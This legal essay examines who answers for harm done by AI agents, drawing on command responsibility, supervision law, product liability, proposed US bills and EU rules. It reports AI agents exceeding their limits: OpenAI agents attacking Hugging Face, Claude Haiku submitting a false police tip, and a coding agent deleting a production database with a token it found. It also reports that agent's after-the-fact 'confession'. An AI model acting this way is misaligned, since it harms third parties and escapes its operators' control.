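General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines from October 1944. In early 1945, Japanese forces killed tens of thousands of civilians in Manila. Yamashita was in the mountains to the north. Many of the killers were naval troops who had only recently come under his authority, and American attacks had wrecked his communications.

A US military commission tried the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death. It reasoned that a commander can be criminally liable when atrocities are widespread and the commander makes no effective attempt to discover and stop them.

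In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the army hanged Yamashita less than three weeks later. The majority held that a commander must take appropriate measures within his power to protect civilians, but it did not review the evidence against him. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because nobody had charged Yamashita with knowing about the crimes, and because the Americans were blaming him for a loss of control they had deliberately caused.

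Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a private army. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 fighters into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup, and many of them murdered, raped and looted. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. He had visited the troops, set up an inquiry and put a few soldiers on trial for looting, but the trial judges thought these efforts were inadequate.

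In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three to two. The majority held that the trial judges had taken too little account of the difficulties of investigating troops in a foreign country. They also objected to judging a commander by a list of measures drawn up in hindsight. As Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the majority's approach, flaws in an inquiry count against a commander only if they were serious and the commander knew of them and had the power to correct them. The dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

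Yamashita's judges read command responsibility strictly, holding a commander responsible even for troops he had lost touch with. The more lenient reading in Bemba's case allows distance to excuse a commander who tried to act. Bemba's acquittal is hard on the victims, but a criminal sentence should depend on what the accused could have done at the time, and Yamashita's judges paid too little attention to that.

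Distance alone would be a poor excuse for someone in charge of an AI agent. Bemba had to rely on officers and foreign officials to learn what had happened across a border, but a company can usually read its agent's log and switch the agent off from another continent. Speed is a better excuse, because an agent can do all the damage before anyone opens the log.

### How it differs from an employer's liability

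Command responsibility punishes commanders for their own failure to act, as it did Mucić, whereas a pizza shop can have to pay for its driver's accident even if the shop did nothing wrong. Because command responsibility is criminal, the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the victim cannot use it to collect money from the commander's employer.

Command responsibility also does not require employment, pay or a contract. It therefore suits militias and rebel armies, whose leaders could otherwise say that the fighters were volunteers who came and went as they pleased. The same logic would cover a loosely affiliated principal who can actually stop the wrongdoers, but not one who merely benefits or lends a name.

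Lawyers disagree about what the superior is guilty of. Article 28 makes superiors responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, and *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) describes this as the prevailing view. On the other view, which the Yugoslavia tribunal took in some cases, superiors are guilty only of neglecting their own duty, and the gravity of the crimes affects how severely the court treats that neglect. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the second view because they consider it fairer. It also makes the doctrine easier to extend to software, because a court judging the superior's neglect has less reason to ask whether the software was guilty of anything.

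### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that judges extend command responsibility by treating military AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the people who use them.

Their main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to score people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, that about one in ten identifications was wrong, and that analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. The Israeli military has described such systems as tools that help analysts.

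Scharf and Bazzy start from a commander's duties to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations, and discipline offenders. For a digital subordinate, training would mean designing and testing it to respect the laws of war, and intervening would mean watching it in real time and being able to override it. They accept that disciplining software makes no sense and would discipline the humans responsible instead.

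They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, since each influences which targets the system selects. A programmer who trains a system on biased data may affect more strikes than any officer in the field.

This part of the proposal goes too far. Delalić also had influence, but the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted him because he did not have control. An engineer who finished work on a system two years ago cannot order it out of a battle. If a developer deliberately built the system to hit civilians, prosecutors could charge the developer as a participant in the crime without treating anyone as a commander.

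Lavender is also an odd example of a subordinate, because a human approved each target. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that such systems do not make decisions autonomously. A commander who demands that an analyst approve each name in 20 seconds has a human subordinate to answer for. A prosecutor would still have to show that the analyst committed a war crime and did not just make a mistake.

To deal with that problem, Scharf and Bazzy suggest also charging people as accessories to what they call "digital co-perpetrators". They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for helping to supply weapons for an attack on a village. But the rule on accessories requires that the accused helped a group of people who shared a criminal purpose, as Katanga did, and software is not a group of people.

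Under their theory, people would also be guilty if they knew of a serious risk of unlawful harm and went ahead anyway. Spadaro reports, as do Buchan and Tsagourias, that the ICC generally requires more. Its judges have excluded recklessness from the general standard and required virtual certainty that the result would follow.

### Why a weapon may not be a subordinate

Spadaro rejects the idea of a digital subordinate. Its supporters point out that a commander can replace an autonomous weapon, withdraw it, or limit where and when it operates. Spadaro replies that commanders do the same with ordinary weapons such as howitzers, which nobody calls subordinates. Control over a tool differs from authority over a person who can understand an order and fear punishment.

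Two further objections concern the other elements. Effective control includes the ability to punish the offender or hand them to a prosecutor. Nobody can do either to a machine, so on Spadaro's reading nobody has effective control over one in the legal sense. The doctrine also requires a subordinate who committed a complete crime, but the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which a machine does not have.

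Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a complete crime, so it can fail to apply even when a soldier operates the weapon. Suppose a soldier launches an autonomous drone at a tank, and the drone unexpectedly turns and hits a bus. The soldier did not intend to attack civilians and has committed no war crime, so the commander has no crime to answer for.

In Spadaro's view, commanders still have duties concerning the drone. Once it has hit one bus, the soldier and the commander both know about the danger. If the soldier sends it out again with the state of mind that the crime requires, the commander can be liable for failing to stop the soldier. The commander may have to ground the drone until engineers have fixed it. Before any accident, the commander should make sure that operators understand how it works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off.

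### The case for autonomous cyber weapons

Buchan and Tsagourias take the opposite view for cyber weapons, which are programs that attack an enemy's computers. One of their examples is Stuxnet, which spread through the computers of an Iranian nuclear plant and made the plant's centrifuges spin until many broke. The plant had no connection to the internet, so whoever released the program could not communicate with it afterwards.

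They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon resembles the relationship with a soldier. The weapon and the soldier both work within a system of orders, reports and corrections, though the commander controls the soldier through authority and the weapon through technical means. Whether that control is effective depends on the facts. A weapon that reports each target and waits for orders is under effective control, while one that the commander has lost track of in a closed network may not be.

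In their view, the subordinate need only have committed the wrongful act and need not have had a guilty state of mind. They compare the weapon to a mentally ill soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may have a defence, but the commander who could have prevented the killings is still liable. Spadaro replies that such a defence excuses an unusual soldier, whereas no machine can have a guilty mind. The comparison is therefore weak support for a rule that covers every machine.

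They are more demanding than Spadaro about what a commander should know. A commander cannot plead ignorance of technology, accept the weapon's reports without question, or leave a safety update uninstalled. If the weapon is loose in a civilian network and nobody can reach it, the commander may have to warn the enemy.

But they exclude manufacturers and most developers from the doctrine, since these do not decide when to use the weapon or against whom. They also accept that command responsibility cannot arise when a weapon goes "rogue", meaning that it pursues a goal outside the framework of its orders.

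If the exception for rogue weapons applied to AI agents, it might excuse OpenAI for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were pursuing something outside their assigned task. This is the kind of case that worries people most. Buchan and Tsagourias reduce the problem by adding that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon without testing it or being able to control it, so a commander who does is at fault for releasing it.

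### What carries over to AI agents

Spadaro has the better argument about criminal convictions. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Defence lawyers would argue that the same caution applies to rules about who answers for a crime, and that argument seems right. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to make the change, but states could amend the treaty if they thought it necessary.

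Most of the doctrine carries over as a guide to what a careful supervisor of AI agents should do. Effective control depends on who can in practice stop the agent, change its instructions or take away its tools, regardless of job titles or contracts.

The knowledge element may work even better for software than for troops, because an AI agent usually leaves a log, whereas soldiers hide their crimes. But the log may be far too long, and Buchan and Tsagourias note that a court cannot infer actual knowledge from reports too large or complex for the commander to understand. The "should have known" test handles this better because it lets the court ask why the commander chose a system whose reports nobody could read.

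The duty to prevent carries over to AI agents almost unchanged, and the duty to punish becomes a duty to correct the fault and report it. Buchan and Tsagourias read the duty to repress this way, so that it includes patching or withdrawing a weapon. The requirement that a subordinate committed a crime does not carry over, so any rule for AI agents has to replace it with something else, as several rules outside war already do.

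### Supervision in civil and professional law

The closest civil counterpart is negligent supervision. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to an island for training and went to bed. Seven boys escaped, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owners a duty of care. The boys were not its employees, but its officers had control over them and good reason to expect an escape by boat.

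In the United States, a claim for negligent supervision of an employee often fails unless the employee committed a tort. A person harmed by an AI agent can avoid that problem by arguing that the agent was a tool that someone used carelessly. They still have to prove that better supervision would have prevented the harm.

Lawyers have a more detailed duty to supervise the people and services that help them. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, applies to "nonlawyer assistance" (changed from "assistants" in 2012). Partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep this help consistent with a lawyer's professional duties. A supervising lawyer is responsible for an assistant's conduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to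 act.

The rule covers conduct that would break the professional rules "if engaged in by a lawyer". A paralegal who leaks a client's secret has not broken those rules, which bind only lawyers, but the supervising lawyer can still be responsible because the leak would be a breach if a lawyer had done it. Similar wording for AI agents would solve the problem of the missing crime, because a regulator could ask whether an agent's act would be a violation if its supervisor had done it, without deciding what the software intended.

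The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers at law firms must set clear policies on using the technology, and supervisors must make sure their staff follow them.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after their opponents said they could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 under a different rule, and remarked that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

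### Corporate officers and rats in a warehouse

American criminal law has a stricter rule for executives in some regulated industries. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park. He asked his staff and learned that a vice-president was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned a few months later and found rodents again.

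In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, who had been fined $250 under the federal food and drug statute. The prosecution did not have to prove that Park knew about the contaminated food or had helped cause it. It had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. Park knew of earlier problems in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt the people he was relying on.

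Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The offence is the contaminated food itself, so no subordinate has to be guilty. That makes the doctrine a much better model for AI agents than command responsibility. A legislature could forbid a result, such as sending voters a false polling date, and punish the officer who had the power to prevent it.

The doctrine allows punishment without proof of knowledge, which is tolerable when the penalty is a $250 fine but much harder to justify when it is prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not shown that they knew their eggs were contaminated. Courts apply the doctrine mainly to statutes on food, drugs and similar risks to public health, and they could not extend it to AI agents without a supporting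 statute.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) have proposed a bill that would make people criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the bill would amend the CFAA, the hacking statute that requires intent. The bill has separate tests for operators and developers, which 葉 describes roughly as follows.

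| | Command responsibility | Operator under the bill | Developer under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Effective control over a subordinate | Operating the AI agent | Having developed the AI agent |
| State of mind | Knew of the crimes; a military commander is also liable if they should have known | Knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | Knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack |
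| Failure | Took no necessary and reasonable measures | Operated the agent despite that knowledge | Put no reasonable safeguards in place against hacking |

The operator test is narrow because most people who start an AI agent do not know that it will damage somebody's computer. The word "recklessly" could also cause problems under either reading. If it describes the agent, a court would have to find that software had a state of mind, which is the problem the bill should remove. If it describes the operator, it adds little, because someone who knows what the agent will do is already more culpable than a reckless person.

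The developer test is much broader. It resembles the "should have known" standard that Article 28 reserves for military commanders, although developers are civilians. It is stricter in one respect, because the developer needs to know only what the agent can do, whereas a commander must have had reason to know that crimes were happening or about to happen. Every leading developer tests its models for hacking ability, so almost every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

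OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case. It would probably not be responsible under the operator test, since nobody seems to have known that the agents would attack another company. Under the developer test, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability. It had also reduced the usual safeguards. Its best defence would be that isolating the agents was a reasonable safeguard, even though the isolation failed.

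Spadaro's objection to a negligence standard for war crimes also applies to AI developers. A conviction should rest on personal fault, and a developer can make an honest mistake about which safeguards are enough. The case for civil liability is stronger because it requires compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. However, a company has more control over its safeguards than Yamashita had over the sailors in Manila.

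Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot switch the model off afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards. A test based on effective control would no longer apply to them after release. The bill's developer test, as 葉 describes it, has no such limit, so a court would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable.

Murphy has said that executives could face prison if their products cause damage. A law to that effect would need careful drafting, because a large developer has many executives and few of them decide how to contain an agent. The test in *Park*, whether a person had the authority to prevent the problem, is a sensible way to choose among them.

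The senators had introduced the bill by 1 October 2026, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had promoted it at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his position put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. If Congress does not pass the bill before its two-year term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

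### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune reported the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

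Command responsibility does not apply, as there was no war and no human subordinate, but its elements still help to sort out what went wrong. Anthropic plainly had effective control, since it could stop the model and cut its connection to the internet. It is harder to say when the company should have known. It ran the system and could check what the model had done, and two months is a long time for a false statement to the police to go unnoticed.

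After detecting the problem, Anthropic reported it and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Spadaro would expect the same of a commander whose weapon has malfunctioned once. Anthropic judged the impact of the incidents minimal, and the spam filter seems to have prevented any harm in Philadelphia. But the company could not have known in July that the police would ignore the tip. If detectives had believed it, they could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person.

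A duty to notice is therefore worth little without a time limit. The law requires little reporting. At the Senate hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting of rogue AI models, according to 葉. Paul Ohm told the senators that no law required AI companies to report when outsiders hacked their most advanced models or hostile groups used them. In 2025 California set a 15-day deadline for reporting certain critical safety incidents, but these mainly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and a spam tip about a murder would not qualify.

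A sensible rule would set separate deadlines for checking an agent's actions on outside systems and for telling the people affected. Both would run from when a careful company would have noticed the problem, so that a company couldn't postpone its duty to report by not looking.

### The party's officials

No court would convict anyone at the party under command responsibility, because a wrong polling date is not a war crime and no human subordinate committed any crime. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply either, because the assistant did not hack anything.

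The doctrine's elements are more useful for deciding which officials were careless. The official who runs the volunteer program could close accounts and stop the assistant, and so had something close to effective control. The party's chair may have had the same formal power but no reason to look at a volunteer's messages. Neither the candidate nor the volunteer could supervise what the sub-agent was writing.

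Nobody at the party knew about the mistake before the texts went out. Under the military standard, the program's manager should have known that an unchecked assistant might get a date wrong, and should have arranged for somebody to read the message first. Under the civilian standard, the manager would be responsible only if they had received a clear warning, such as an email from the vendor about wrong dates in another state. Ordinary negligence is closer to the military standard, so the lack of such a warning would not protect the party.

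The official who noticed the date and went to lunch is in a much worse position. If they had access to the assistant, they had the knowledge, power and time to act. They should have stopped any remaining messages, sent a correction to all 40,000 voters, and warned the local election offices to expect calls from confused voters. Without access, they could at least have phoned someone who had it. Under a rule like the one for lawyers, the official would be personally responsible for every voter whom a prompt correction would have reached. That would be fair, but no such rule exists for political parties.

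## Products built around another company's model

The party official who noticed the wrong polling date could have stopped the assistant, but only the vendor could have redesigned it. The vendor could not retrain the underlying model, which another company had made. Because each company made part of the product, each can say the fault lay in the other's part.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But few American precedents show who pays for harm done by a rogue agent, or how careful a company must be when it develops one.

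### How a wrapper divides control

Brinsa gives the example of a worker who asks an AI agent to deal with a customer's complaint, expecting a draft reply. The worker's employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the product has set it to send messages without asking. If the agent then emails out private information, Brinsa attributes the harm to the way instructions, permissions and product design interacted, not to any single instruction.

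Brinsa puts the model's maker and the product's builder in one "developer layer", but says the word "developer" is too imprecise to settle liability. The model developer writes the usage rules and determines, through training, how the model tends to behave when a request is unclear or something goes wrong. But the model developer usually doesn't know which tools a particular builder has attached.

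The company that builds a product around another company's model decides how much harm the model's mistakes can do. A model that makes one bad mistake in a thousand requests is a nuisance in a program that drafts emails for review, and much more dangerous in one that sends them. The deployer then supplies the passwords and data, and the user sets the task. Making the product safe requires both the model developer, who knows the model's weaknesses best, and the builder, who knows what those weaknesses could do in the product.

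### Shadow principals

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law cannot deal properly with the companies that design, build and market AI agents. An agent is supposed to act for its user, but the company also has a persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence on it that is hidden from the user. Lee calls such a company a shadow principal. The label fits the vendor of a wrapper at least as well as the company that trained the model.

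The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that uses standing instructions and tool connections, which the user never sees, to favour shops that share their revenue with it. The example is much like Riedl and Desai's shopping agent. The software owes no duties, and the company is not obviously the user's agent or the software's principal, so nobody clearly owes the user loyalty. Lee wants to keep agency law and adapt its existing duties to cover such companies.

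One objection is that a company can influence conduct without controlling it. A carmaker's choice of brakes affects every journey, but the driver does not work for the carmaker. If the brakes fail, product liability law applies. Herbosch would rely on that law for AI too, with small changes, while Desai and Riedl would rather have engineers build loyalty into the software.

The comparison with cars helps Lee in one respect. A carmaker has little influence over a car once it leaves the factory, but a vendor can rewrite an agent's standing instructions overnight, for every user at once. This looks much more like the continuing power to give orders that counts as control in agency law.

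A better objection is that courts may not need a new category. Software cannot be a legal agent, but the company that sells it can. If a vendor offers to shop for its customers and runs the software itself, a court could treat the vendor as the customers' legal agent and the software as the vendor's tool. The vendor would then owe its customers a duty of loyalty directly, and taking a secret commission would breach it. The vendor's terms of service would probably deny that it is their agent, but Dish Network's contract also denied that its retailer was its agent, and the court looked at how the companies had behaved.

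This solution works less well for the model developer, which has promised the user nothing, and it does little for strangers.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court has allowed a claim to proceed against a software company on the theory that it acted as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

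Workday replied that it was not the employer, but the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that Workday could be such an agent. According to Mobley's complaint, employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job, namely rejecting some applicants and passing others on. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable just because an employer used one to filter applicants, since the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

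The agent in this ruling is Workday, not its software, which fits the Restatement's view that software cannot be a legal agent. Workday would also be liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not Mobley sued the employers.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so the group could be enormous. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot sue under the age statute over practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. The claims can proceed, but neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do.

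Lin's reasoning depends on a definition in the discrimination statutes, and most tort law has nothing similar. The reasoning would also be hard to extend to the developer of a general-purpose model. Employers delegated screening to Workday, but a company that only sells access to a model has not taken over anyone's hiring.

### Defects, warnings and components

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product even if they have no contract with the maker. Baker McKenzie expects the rules on defects, component parts and warnings to play a significant role in California lawsuits over AI agents, because defendants there can no longer blame the AI's autonomy.

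American courts first have to decide whether the software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. An AI agent's false statement may look more like a mistake in a book than a defect in a machine.

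UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a more recent case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother sued over a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in building its model into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

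Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. An AI agent that deletes files without asking might fail either test, since a confirmation step would be easy to add.

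A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. A label saying that the agent "may make mistakes" would help a careful user decide what to check. It would not excuse a vendor that could easily have removed the danger by changing the design, and strangers harmed by the agent would not see it.

The rule on components matters most to model developers. Suppose a company sells an electric motor to a saw maker. If the motor is defective and overheats, starting a fire, the motor's maker is liable. If the motor works properly but the saw has no guard, only the saw's maker is liable, unless the motor's maker took a substantial part in designing the motor into the saw and that design made the saw defective.

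This is a sensible rule for a supplier that cannot foresee every use of its component. Applied to AI, it would usually protect a developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model, but it would not protect one whose engineers helped a customer decide which actions the agent could take without approval.

A language model is an unusual component because it chooses the AI agent's next action, whereas a motor turns when someone presses a switch. Much of the product's behaviour therefore comes from the model, and a court has to decide which errors make it defective. Every language model sometimes makes false statements, so a single wrong answer probably shouldn't count as a defect, but a strong tendency to take destructive actions when the model meets an obstacle might.

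Component makers sometimes have to warn about the dangers of parts that others will add. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), companies had sold the US Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, and the Navy added the parts. The US Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that the makers had a duty to warn if they had reason to know that the finished equipment was likely to be dangerous and no reason to believe that its users would realise this. A model doesn't need any particular dangerous tool to work, so this rule would not cover most developers. A developer that markets its model for running commands unsupervised would be closer to being covered.

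A maker may escape liability if somebody substantially modified the product after it left the maker's control. Removing a model's safeguards is a plausible example, but writing standing instructions and attaching tools is not, because developers sell access to their models for that purpose.

Even a clear defect does not always lead to compensation, because American product liability law covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but usually not purely financial loss.

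### The new European rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 settles most of these questions. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to pass laws to give it effect. Article 4 expressly defines software as a product, and the preamble makes clear that this includes software used over the internet. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so the mushroom encyclopedia would probably still be outside the law.

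Under Article 8, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of fault. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The vendor of a wrapper is the product's manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside can be a component manufacturer, so an injured person can sue both.

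Article 11 lets a component maker avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A model developer could use this defence if the vendor had attached a payment tool without a spending limit. The defence would be harder to use if the model exceeded a limit the vendor had set.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability if the defect lies in a part they did not affect. The original manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise later while it still controls the product, for example because it can send software updates. This rule suits AI agents well because vendors keep changing them after sale.

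The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Only people, not companies, can claim these advantages, and only for some kinds of harm. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and it is uncertain whether software alone counts.

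The EU AI Act sets out what companies must do before any harm happens, but gives victims no claim for damages. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

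The Act imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including tools that screen job applicants and systems meant to influence how people vote. The provider, normally the company that sells the system under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

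In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 25. They will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and elections, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The same amendment put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities will generally supervise products built on another company's model, so they may have to investigate a product without regulating the model inside it.

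Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Ignoring a safety duty in the AI Act could therefore make a later claim against the vendor much easier to prove.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS database deletion shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility even when the parties agree on most of the facts. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab responded for the company that hosted the database in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

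PocketOS was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud host. It searched for a token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.

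The volume contained the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, and PocketOS could no longer see the backups either. The next morning, customers arrived at car rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks and that nothing had warned PocketOS how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though none of those listed was limited to a single type of action. But he conceded that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". He also confirmed that there would have been 48 hours to undo the same deletion if it had been made through Railway's website.

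Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups and added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained, which conflicts with Railway's statement that the customer had all its data back. When that article appeared, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly.

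| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | How the model tends to react to an obstacle | Trained the model to stop and ask more reliably |
| Anysphere (maker of the coding product) | Standing instructions, tools and approval steps | Blocked the deletion until a person approved it |
| Railway (cloud host) | Token permissions, deletion rules and disaster backups | Delayed the deletion, as its website already did |
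| PocketOS (customer) | Project rules, stored tokens and its own outside backups | Kept the token out of reach and made more recent backups |

Any one of these changes might have saved the database or reduced the damage, so each party can truthfully say that another could have prevented the loss. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. That text is decent evidence of what the rules were but weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

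Railway seems to have had the easiest and most effective precaution available. It had already built the delay for its website and extended it to the other route within days. PocketOS also had a simple precaution available, but Crane's mistake is easier to excuse if nothing indicated how much access the token gave.

The case against Anysphere depends partly on its advertising. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. A court could treat this as a promise about the product's safety, though Anysphere would argue that "can stop" does not mean "will stop". Information Age reports Crane's view that Cursor's safeguards and PocketOS's own rules failed at the same time.

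Anthropic had the least influence over the system around the model, since it did not choose the token, the approval steps or the deletion rules. But the decision to delete the volume came from its model. If tests showed that the model often took destructive shortcuts despite clear instructions, that would be a good argument that the component was defective. One incident is not enough to show this. Crane called the incident a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backups, and deferred the question of the model's responsibility.

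PocketOS would struggle to recover much under product liability law. Its losses look mainly financial, and US product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The new EU directive would not help because PocketOS is a company and used the data for business. Its claims would therefore depend mostly on its contracts with Anysphere and Railway. The car rental firms are in a weaker position because they chose only PocketOS among these suppliers, and PocketOS was itself a victim.

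### Who would pay under the proposed reforms

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if they had taken "all possible care". For a design claim, the victim would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that phrase.

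Under the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could hold the deployer liable in its place. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Barnes & Thornburg reports that a draft called the Trump America AI Act contains similar rules.

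Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, reasonable care would not be a defence under the draft.

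The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a template bill for states that treats developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless somebody else has substantially altered the model. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised framework for managing risk.

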